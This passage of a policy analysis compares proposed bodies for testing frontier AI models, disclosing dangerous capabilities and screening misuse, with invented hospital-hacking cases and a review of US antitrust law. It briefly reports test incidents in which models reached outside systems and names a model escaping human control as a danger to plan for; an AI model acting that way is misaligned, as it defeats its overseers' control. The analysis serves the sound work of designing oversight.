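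A regulator could instead assign assessors to developers, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one. It could also repeat a sample of each assessor's tests and publish any differences in the results. Assigning assessors would reduce competition among them, which might otherwise lead them to find better or cheaper ways of testing.

The incentive also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a crime that someone else commits with its product. If the developer saw only a 0.1% chance of the $5 billion loss, protection would be worth $5 million a year, and neither certificate would be worth the cost. A legislature could make a certificate more valuable by increasing liability for developers without one.

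That would fit the Dumfries House Principles, industry-backed guidelines that King Charles III presented to AI companies on 4 December. Under them, AI developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Misuse of a model that can write exploits is surely foreseeable. But the principles are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National.

California lawmakers have considered several parts of this design. The state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require an outside audit. Another bill, SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to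 enrol with a state agency and let people report them for misconduct.

Enrolment alone wouldn't give a developer a reason to hire an auditor, but it could make lenient auditors easier to identify. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Congress could limit that influence by passing Anthropic's draft bill, which would override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two other federal drafts, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, include their own provisions for IVOs.

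### The White House commitment

President Trump signed a voluntary pact with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

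The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
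- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the promise that models will not hack other systems to a series of accidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test had reached outside systems.

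The accord therefore deals more with misbehaving models than with misuse by people. The first layer could cover misuse, since a company might monitor cyber capabilities by watching how customers use them. But the reported text doesn't mention customers, jailbreaks or stolen accounts, so a company could arguably keep its promises without noticing that a thief was using the hospital researcher's password.

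On 3 December officials met the signatories and set the following dates, according to Reuters:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

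*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the White House statement. The companies are due to produce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the end of December, so the controls themselves may come much later. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards. It could use that month to learn how the company's systems work, but it would have no agreed minimum to judge them against.

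Companies' earlier promises to the White House suggest that political support for such pacts can fade. In 2023, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised the Biden administration that they would test their models and make progress on sharing information. Shortly before the next president took office, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would continue (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't break a promise, and several companies had made real progress by then, but the commitments were voluntary, so nobody could have made the companies continue.

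### The designs compared

| Design | Who governs? | Who pays? | Who sees models before release? | Must developers join? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | A mostly independent board, with government backing | Mostly industry | The body | Later, if its tests prove reliable | Nobody at first, later the body |
| SAFA | Leaders still to be chosen, with no federal oversight | Presumably its members | Outside testers, perhaps SAFA too | Not settled | Nobody, under the reported plan |
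| Amodei's agency | Federal government | Presumably taxpayers | The agency | Yes | The agency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Not stated | Registered evaluators | Yes, above a certain size | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | CAISI and other agencies | No | CAISI cannot |
| Ball's assessors | Private bodies under government licence | Presumably developers | The chosen assessor | No, but they gain legal protection | Nobody, though the assessor can withdraw its certificate |
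| White House commitment | Each company | Each company | The company's auditor | No | Only the company |

The last column leaves out export controls, which the government could still use under most of these designs. Anthropic's draft bill is the exception, because it would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model.

### Would the largest developers write rules for their rivals?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with these developers, so it has its own interest in how the rules are set.

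Safety rules could harm a small competitor even if every rule sounded reasonable. For example, a $20 million assessment would cost less than 0.1% of yearly revenue for a developer with $30 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $200 million. The smaller company might drop a model that was no more dangerous than its rival's.

Hassabis would exempt start-ups, and Anthropic's framework exempts companies below its revenue and spending limits. But a small company can build a dangerous model or get one by altering someone else's open-weight model. A size threshold therefore protects the public less well than a capability threshold, though it protects competition better. A body could test every sufficiently capable model and charge developers according to their revenue, much as FINRA sets its membership fees.

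The companies could also influence which dangers count. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is recommending rules and also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. FARO would concentrate on national security and public safety. A company that did well on its cyber and weapons tests might seem safe even if fraudsters used its models every day.

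An independent board majority would help to answer Cohere's cartel charge, as would a federal supervisor that had to approve the rules. The reports on SAFA describe no independent majority, and its founders have given up on a federal supervisor for now, so the charge is stronger against SAFA than against the plan Hassabis published in July. Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree among themselves.

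In November Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had criticised, in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six governments also backed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. Cohere's signature supports Gomez's claim that he objects to who makes the rules, not to having rules.

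### Access, politics and penalties

Most of these bodies would have to ask developers for access. An auditor under the White House accord would have a contract, but the company that hired it could choose a different auditor the following year. SAFA and the early version of Hassabis's body might get better access because developers helped to design them, but neither could do anything if a developer refused.

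A legal duty would solve part of this problem, but a developer could still submit a well-protected version of its model and later release one with weaker filters. The assessor could guard against this by running unannounced tests, like GAO's, after the launch.

The main objection to a state agency is that politicians could use it to reward or punish companies. After the Fable 5 suspension, the R Street Institute described the export-control order as "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient. Amodei's agency would have a similar power over every frontier developer. Its supporters can reply that officials already have such power and that a law could at least set criteria and deadlines. Anthropic's draft bill goes further by leaving the decision to a judge, though attackers could use the model until the judge rules.

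Industry-funded bodies are also subject to politics. TechCentral points out that the body Hassabis proposed would still answer to the US government. The people SAFA's working group had considered for its leadership included Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list, but the names suggest that the companies wanted someone with influence in Washington.

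Suitable technical experts often have ties to several of the organisations involved. One candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. SAFA could exclude these experts from decisions about companies they have ties to, and publish its reasons for each decision.

Governments outside the United States would have little say in the body Hassabis proposes. TechCentral observes that African governments would have no voice in it, though it could affect which models reach their countries. Hassabis doesn't explain how the plan would make Chinese developers submit their models. A compulsory test could keep a Chinese company's service out of the US market, but not its published weights.

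Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary standards will work, arguing that a standard without penalties is only a suggestion. He notes that the international bodies that set standards for banking and for preventing money laundering succeeded because countries and banks faced penalties if they didn't comply.

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* replies that a public promise can become enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, might punish a company that broke its promise. Cato also prefers to let companies choose auditors who don't need a government license, because it thinks licensing would make the system too rigid. But a company could then choose a lenient auditor. The commission would also find it easier to prove that a company never hired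 an auditor than that its controls were not "robust".

### Who would watch the users?

Nearly all these bodies would test models before release, one of the six places to stop misuse. Few have a stated role once customers start sending requests.

| Design | Testing before release | Vetting users | Filtering requests | Monitoring accounts | Reporting to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | Main task | No stated role | Possibly, when flaws need repair | No stated role | No stated role |
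| SAFA | Supports outside testers | No stated role | No stated role | No stated role | Rules for incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Required | No stated role | No stated role | No stated role | Major incidents and imminent risks |
| CAISI | Main task | No stated role | Tests filters if developers agree | No stated role | No general duty |
| Ball's assessors | If their standards require it | If their standards require it | If their standards require it | If their standards require it | If their standards require it |
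| White House commitment | Internal controls and an outside audit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Monitors models, not expressly users | Reports to the company's board |

None of these bodies has a stated role in checks outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, either.

Most of these plans would therefore change little for the hospital's researcher. A testing body could establish that a model can write exploits, but Anthropic or OpenAI would still decide, each by its own criteria, whether she may use it to do so, and she would have nowhere else to appeal. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* criticises this lack of consistency and independent oversight in company-run access programmes.

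Ball's scheme could change that because the legal protection concerns misuse by customers. An assessor could refuse a certificate to a developer that admitted people with false identities or ignored obvious signs of an attack. It could also send in test applicants, some honest and some not, and count how many the developer judged correctly. But it would still check the developer's work only from time to time, so it would probably miss a stolen password used between audits.

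Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes something closer to user vetting, according to Biometric Update. A developer whose model posed a serious cyber risk would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access. The developer would have to provide a form of trusted access but would not have to wait for a licence. A regulator could then compare developers' criteria and ask why one accepted an applicant another had rejected.

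SAFA could do some of the same work without a new law. Its planned incident-reporting rules could include a common form for warnings about dangerous customers, and its accredited auditors could check how developers handle those warnings. Neither measure is in the reported plan, which also doesn't specify who would receive a warning about the thief using the researcher's account or who could tell the other developers to look for him.

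## How would a hybrid body divide the work, from first warning to decision?

In 2024 two groups of researchers worked out in some detail who should receive a developer's warning and who should act on it. Both focused more on dangerous models than on dangerous users. Warnings about the two need different procedures, because a worrying new skill may appear in a model a few times a year, while a large developer's filters may flag a thousand users a day, most of them innocent.

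### Reporting a dangerous skill

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a repair before the public hears about the flaw. The paper proposes treating a model's dangerous new skill in much the same way.

The developer is usually the first to find a capability that could be misused, but a contractor, government tester or outside researcher could also find it. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally a new government office, which works out what kind of danger it poses. The coordinator then alerts the defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, including the developer itself, cloud companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies.

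For each kind of danger, a lead agency would bring together in advance those who would have to defend against it. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for cyberattacks, the health department for biological weapons and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for nuclear weapons. The coordinator would handle any danger without an obvious lead agency, such as a model that escapes human control. The President and the National Security Council would also hear of any danger that could kill hundreds of people.

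A report would contain the test results, the planned safeguards and details of the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing model. To rank reports by urgency, O'Brien's team proposes copying a system for software flaws that rates each flaw with an instruction, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". Officials would still have to agree on what the ratings mean, since one official might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another might take it to mean a thousand.

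The office would have 15 staff and cost about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. It is not obvious who should run it. A shorter version of the plan, published by the Federation of American Scientists, puts it in BIS, the export-control bureau. Companies might speak more openly to CAISI because it is not a regulator. A private coordinator could start without a new law and hire more easily, but it would hold information that hostile states want to steal. Largely for that reason, O'Brien's team prefers a government office.

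### Who may see what

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, paid more attention to what each recipient should see.

| Information | Government | Other participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer trains and deploys its models | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous skills, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
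| Safeguards, including ones that failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer would receive information only if it also contributed some. This would give companies a reason to join, but a careless developer that stayed out would miss the warnings, even though its customers may need them most. The independent experts would advise both developers and the government, particularly in fields where the government lacks specialists.

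Rivals would get some reports without the reporting company's name, but the government would know who sent them. In a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage developers from testing thoroughly, so a compulsory scheme should protect companies from lawsuits over what they report. Kolt and colleagues leave open how soon a developer must report.

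### What exists so far

The White House's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, most closely resembles O'Brien's coordinator, but it receives reports of software flaws, not reports that a model has become good at finding them, as O'Brien's office would. Gold Eagle passes suitable reports to the platform CISA already used to coordinate repairs, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Experts whom Geller (2026) consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much, but they expected some help from Gold Eagle in deciding what to patch first.

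The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 covers another part of the design by letting officials assess a model's cyber capabilities before release. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement resembles the exchange among developers that Kolt describes.

Nobody has joined these parts together. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) describes a central body for sharing AI security information that had yet to be founded, with its membership, fees and levels of access still undecided. Information sharing on biology is further behind. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, channels exist for cyber threats, but government and industry have no ready-made way to share information about biological risks.

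### An invented case: the model that can break into hospitals

The developer, the model and the figures in this case are invented. Sixty days before a planned release, testers ask a new model to break into a copy of the remote-access software that many hospitals use. It succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts without human help, whereas the previous model failed every time.

#### Who hears first?

The developer could rule out a mistake in the test before reporting a warning. This would spare officials some false alarms, but a company close to a launch has a reason to keep checking. A deadline of 72 hours after the first result would limit the delay, provided the developer could mark the report as unconfirmed. Today the timing depends on the developer's own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its policy on sharing information, because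 the company committed only to "aim to" tell the government about a serious unresolved risk.

The developer could report directly to CISA, which is the quickest route when the danger is obviously a cyber one. But a model that is good at hacking may also be good at virology, and then the developer would have to find and brief several agencies. With a coordinator, the developer could file its report in one place. It could also call CISA the same day, since O'Brien's design allows direct contact.

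Someone then has to repeat the test. The developer can do it fastest, but CAISI can also run it on rivals' models to find out whether other models have the skill too.

#### What stays secret?

CISA needs the full results. Each software maker needs to know only about the flaws in its own products. Rival AI developers need to know that the skill has appeared, because their models may have it too, but they don't need to know the flaws or the prompts that revealed them.

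The developer could warn its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, and its engineers could answer technical questions. A government coordinator could also reach developers outside the Forum, and it has no commercial reason to make the warning vague. In either case, removing the company's name would probably do little to hide its identity, because there are few frontier developers and competitors often know who is about to launch a model.

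#### How do defenders get a head start?

Suppose the model finds 240 genuine flaws in software that hospitals use, and the software's makers can repair 40 a week. Repairing them all would take six weeks, so the timing of their access to the model matters a great deal.

| Makers get access | Last repair is ready | Position on day 60, the release date |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 52 | Hospitals have had 8 days to install the last repairs |
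| Day 33, after a full 30-day government review | Day 75 | Makers still need 15 days |

The second row follows from the wording of the White House order, which puts the government's review before other partners' access. A long review could therefore use up the defenders' head start. Officials and software makers could instead work at the same time, but officials might then find a serious problem in a model that outsiders were already using.

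The developer could choose these early partners on its own, as Anthropic did at first in Project Glasswing. The developer knows who can use the model well and can start the same day. Officials are more likely to know which products run in thousands of small hospitals and which companies have ties to a hostile state. They could supply a list of essential products and object to particular partners, leaving the other choices to the developer.

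Gold Eagle could prioritize the flaws that attackers can reach from the internet. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it mainly as a coordinator that doesn't order companies to fix anything. If a manufacturer ignored a flaw, Gold Eagle could warn hospitals to disconnect the product.

#### Who sets the conditions?

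A developer that sets its own release conditions can tailor them to its filters and change them quickly, but it may accept a weak filter to keep its launch date. A government agency can hold every developer to the same standard, but it might prescribe a technique that soon becomes outdated.

The agency could set the required result, for example that a team of skilled testers must fail to get a working exploit from the model in 200 hours. The developer would choose how to meet it, whether through better filters, closer monitoring or trusted access. CAISI would run the test.

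#### Who can delay the release?

The developer can postpone its own launch. US officials would have to use export controls, as with Fable 5, or informal pressure. Gold reported in July that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model.

If Congress created a power to delay releases, it could combine an agency's speed with a judge's independence. The agency could delay a release for 14 days, with written reasons, but would need a judge's approval for a longer delay.

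If a release delay ends when the deadline passes without a decision, an understaffed agency may have to allow a dangerous model to be released. If the delay continues, officials can block a harmless model by doing nothing. Industry representatives had objected to a longer review under the June order because it would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Ending the delay automatically would address that objection, but only an agency with enough testers could do so safely.

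### An invented case: one project, three developers

This user, her requests and the figures are also invented. She has accounts with three developers. She asks the first developer's model which of 40 named hospitals use a certain remote-access product. She asks the second developer's model to find the flaw that last month's patch fixed, and the third developer's model to write a program that encrypts files across a network.

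Each request could be innocent, but together the three look like preparation for a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. The security researcher from the earlier examples would send the same three requests if a group of 40 hospitals had hired her to simulate such an attack.

#### Detection and caseload

Developers are the better choice for scanning because they can do it without moving private conversations. However, each of them sees only a third of the project, while a central office that scanned all three companies' traffic could spot it at once.

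In the earlier example, two stages of automatic filtering left one large developer with about 1,009 flags a day, nine of them genuine. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read each flagged conversation and look through the account's history. Reviewing every flag would then take about 336 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour days. To cover weekends, the developer would need about 59 people working five days a week.

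The reviewers' threshold for referring a case determines how much work reaches the clearinghouse. The table uses guesses for the share of cases referred, and assumes that six developers of this size take part and that the clearinghouse spends an hour on each referral.

| What each developer refers | Genuine cases a day | False alarms a day | Clearinghouse staff for one developer | For six developers |
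|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 9 | 1,000 | 126 | 757 |
| Possible misuse | 8 | 100 | 14 | 81 |
| Probable misuse | 6 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Probable misuse with serious harm close at hand | 3 | 1 | Less than 1 | 3 |

If the developer referred every flag, it could do without its 42 reviewers, but the clearinghouse would need three times as many people. A duty that punished developers for every missed case would push them towards the top row, as similar duties have pushed banks. O'Brien's team expected the office it designed to receive at most 1,000 reports a year, about as many as this developer's flags in a day, so that office could not take on user cases as a sideline.

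The strict thresholds in the last two rows have a drawback too. Nobody would refer the hospital project, because each developer's reviewers would rate it as "possible misuse" at most. The clearinghouse could avoid this by using two thresholds. Developers would send a short coded entry for every case of possible misuse, and a computer would compare the entries. People would open a case only after a match, or when one developer's evidence was strong enough by itself.

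#### The minimum data

An entry could contain:

- scrambled versions of the user's phone number, payment card and device number;
- a category, such as "possible ransomware preparation";
- the date and the reviewer's rating;
- technical traces, such as the address of a server the user controls.

The warning that developers share would not contain a name or any part of a conversation. Sharing names instead would catch more people who used several cards and phones, but it would expose every innocent person on the list. Developers could also share only the technical traces, which would reveal less about each person but miss anyone who uses a different server for each account.

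Simple scrambling would not protect a phone number, because there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers and a computer that tried a billion a second would find the right one within ten seconds. The developers should add a secret key to the scrambling and keep that key from the clearinghouse. Each developer would have the key but only its own entries, so a thief would need both the key from a developer and the list from the clearinghouse to recover the numbers on it.

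#### Matching

Developers could compare entries directly with one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) favours direct relationships between companies because they allow closer cooperation and binding commitments. That may suit joint safety research, but here each company would reveal to its competitors which customers it suspects. Six developers would also need 15 links, compared with six to a clearinghouse. However, a clearinghouse creates a single list of suspects that thieves could steal or officials could misuse.

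Whoever matches flagged users across developers will mostly find security professionals. Suppose each of the three developers flags 30,000 of its 100 million users in a month, or about 1,000 a day. If the same people use all three services and the flags are independent, about 27 users would appear on exactly two lists by chance (3 × 0.0003² × 100 million). Suppose also that 50,000 of the users are professional security testers, each with a 5% chance of being flagged by any one developer. About 356 testers would appear on exactly two lists (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 × 50,000) and about six on all three.

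A match is therefore weak evidence against someone whose job involves breaking into computers. The clearinghouse could ask whether any developer has already vetted the user for trusted access. But it shouldn't dismiss her case just because one has, since someone may have stolen her account.

#### Human review

The same payment card links the three accounts, so a person takes over. The clearinghouse's analysts could read all the conversations and would understand the whole project best. Alternatively, each developer's reviewers could reread their own company's conversations and answer the same three questions: whether the user named a target, whether she showed permission to test it, and whether she moved from general questions to working tools.

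The second method keeps the conversations where they are and is probably enough for most matches. If the answers still suggest an attack, the clearinghouse can ask for the relevant passages. Meanwhile, each developer decides what to do with her account on its own service. For 72 hours, it might stop the model from writing exploits for her but leave her other work alone.

#### Referral

The easiest way to settle this case is to call the hospital group's head of security, using the number on the hospital's website rather than one the user supplied. If the group commissioned the test, the clearinghouse closes the case. Otherwise, it sends the case to the FBI, and the hospitals check their remote-access systems that day. If the suspect may work for the hospital, the clearinghouse should contact the FBI before calling, because the call could warn her.

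The clearinghouse can refer the whole project to the police once and apply the same standard to every developer's customers. If the three developers made their own referrals, they might make different decisions about the same person, and each would send the police only part of the evidence. However, a developer holds the original evidence and can make a referral without anyone's agreement. It should still be able to call the police directly when lives are in immediate danger. Privacy law governs how much it may disclose.

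#### The appeal

Suppose the user is the hospital's researcher, and the head of security is on holiday when the clearinghouse calls. All three developers restrict her access within a day, while she still has a contract to finish.

She could appeal to each developer. That is quick when one company's filter made the mistake, but here each company may cite the shared alert, and she would have to win three separate appeals. An independent panel could review the whole file and correct the mistake everywhere. It would cost more, and its members would need to know enough about security testing to recognise a genuine contract.

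The panel could ask for the contract, confirm it with someone else at the hospital and decide within two working days. The clearinghouse would then send the correction to every developer that had received the alert. Entries should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless someone adds new evidence. Without an expiry date, a mistake she never hears about could count against her years later.

### How to notice that the system is failing

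| Failure | How it could happen | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Late warning | A developer keeps rechecking an alarming test | Officials first hear of a skill from journalists or outside researchers |
| Leak | Someone who receives the list of flaws passes it on | Attackers use several listed flaws before the makers publish repairs |
| No one with authority | CISA, the NSA and Commerce each wait for another to act | In a practice run, staff disagree about who can delay a release |
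| Endless delay | Officials keep asking for one more test | Extensions cite no new evidence, and the oldest open case keeps getting older |
| Blacklisting by mistake | Developers close accounts because of a match alone | The panel overturns many restrictions, or honest test accounts lose access at several developers |

A warning can also come late even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose successive versions of a model succeed in 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 of 20 attempts. No step looks alarming, so a rule that required a report only after a sudden jump would never apply. Experts interviewed by O'Brien's team raised this problem and wanted continuous monitoring as models improve. A fixed limit, such as 5 successes in 20, would trigger a report at the third version.

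The clearinghouse can test for leaks by planting a different invented record in each recipient's copy of a list. If an invented record turns up elsewhere, investigators know whose copy to examine first. A leak of real flaws may be harder to prove, since attackers can find the same flaws on their own.

Unclear authority is already a risk in the United States. SC Media reported that when Gold Eagle started, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In October President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of essential services. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out that the task force did not include CISA, which O'Brien's team had wanted to lead on cyber threats. In the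 hospital case, a developer might not know whether to call the task force, CISA or the NSA.

Mistaken blacklisting is probably the easiest failure to miss, because people who lose an account may give up without appealing. A low number of appeals could mean that the developers make few mistakes or that users don't know they can appeal. The panel should therefore review a random sample of restrictions that nobody has challenged. If it checked 200 a month and found 30 wrong, the error rate among unchallenged restrictions would be about 15%.

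## What legal limits would a hybrid body meet?

In the hypothetical ransomware case, three rival developers compare suspicions about one customer, reread her conversations and may send her file to the FBI. US competition law governs what the rivals may agree to, while privacy law and the Fourth Amendment govern the rereading and the referral. If Congress let the clearinghouse punish developers or block models, courts would also ask how much public power a private body may hold and whether the people it blocked had a fair hearing.

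### When does cooperation become collusion?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition.

Public safety does not count as such a benefit by itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Act does not let competitors decide that competition is bad for the public. The same defence would fail for developers who agreed to hold back a dangerous model. Developers who exchange jailbreaks are in a much better legal position because each still decides what to sell and when.

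Rivals may also agree on common tests if they do it fairly. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel conduit helped pack a standards meeting with supporters who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The Supreme Court held that the company could be liable. A few large developers would risk a similar lawsuit if they wrote a test that only their smaller rivals' models failed.

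A developer can lawfully close an account if it reads an alert and makes the decision on its own. If all three developers agree to cut off anyone on the list, they have organised a group boycott. Courts mostly treat boycotts as automatically illegal only when they target competitors, so the hospital's researcher would have a harder case than a security firm whose product competes with the developers' own.

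#### What officials and companies said in 2026

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce these rules. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central's critical commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that they opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. They had issued no replacement by July.

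The argument became public on 12 September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Six days later four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies reduced the value of paid subscriptions by agreeing to slow development.

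Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. That may be its weakness, because executives can praise the same essay without committing their companies to act together. The case concerns the pace of development, not misuse screening, but a joint decision to withhold a model because it was good at hacking would look similar to a court.

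Antitrust officials doubted that the companies needed an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports him saying that none had asked and that the government was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing cyber threats. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies did approach Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Perfil and Law360 accounts may describe different weeks.

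OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. He is probably right about technical warnings, since under the 2014 guidance, properly designed sharing of cyber threat data is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's lawyers warn that the guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates. It also binds only the agencies, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

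#### Clearance and exemptions

A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department restarted the programme on 8 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also requires courts to judge qualifying joint projects under the rule of reason. If the participants have notified the government and lose a case, they owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages under the Sherman Act. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers the Act only partial protection for an agreement to slow down.

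Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an exemption that would cover two activities (Congressional Record, 2026). Companies could exchange information or assistance in good faith to address listed AI security risks, including biological and cyber weapons, model theft and loss of control. They could also coordinate a delay in releasing a model if they first notified the Attorney General in writing. They would not need the Attorney General's approval, and the notice would not be public.

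A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The exemption does not protect boycotts disguised as threat sharing. It would therefore help the clearinghouse match alerts about a ransomware plot, but probably would not help it make every developer drop the same customer. The exemption would not cover alerts about ordinary fraud.

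| What rivals do | Antitrust risk | Protection now | Under the senators' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks and attackers' server addresses | Low | The 2014 guidance and the 2015 cyber-sharing Act, for cyber threats | Exempt |
| Warn each other about a customer, then decide separately | Probably low | A business review letter | Exempt for the listed risks |
| Adopt a common test | Depends on who writes it | A business review letter, perhaps the research Act | Probably exempt if it serves only security |
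| Refuse the same customers | Higher | A business review letter, if the department agrees | Probably not exempt |
| Delay releases together | Highest | No exemption | Exempt after notice |

Google and the head of the health sector's threat-sharing centre support the bill, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A House version (House Rules Committee, 2026) would also deny the exemption if the FTC found bad faith, which might worry companies given Ferguson's views. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

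A hybrid body can avoid most of the legal risk without waiting for Congress to act. Its staff should pass threat data between developers but leave out prices, customer lists and launch plans. Each developer should decide for itself how to respond to an alert, and any decision to delay a model should come from an agency with the legal power to make it.

### Who is doing the searching?

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government and by anyone acting for it. It doesn't restrict a private company acting on its own, so Anthropic may inspect traffic on its own service, subject to its contracts and to privacy statutes. The government usually needs a warrant or another legal basis to direct such an inspection.

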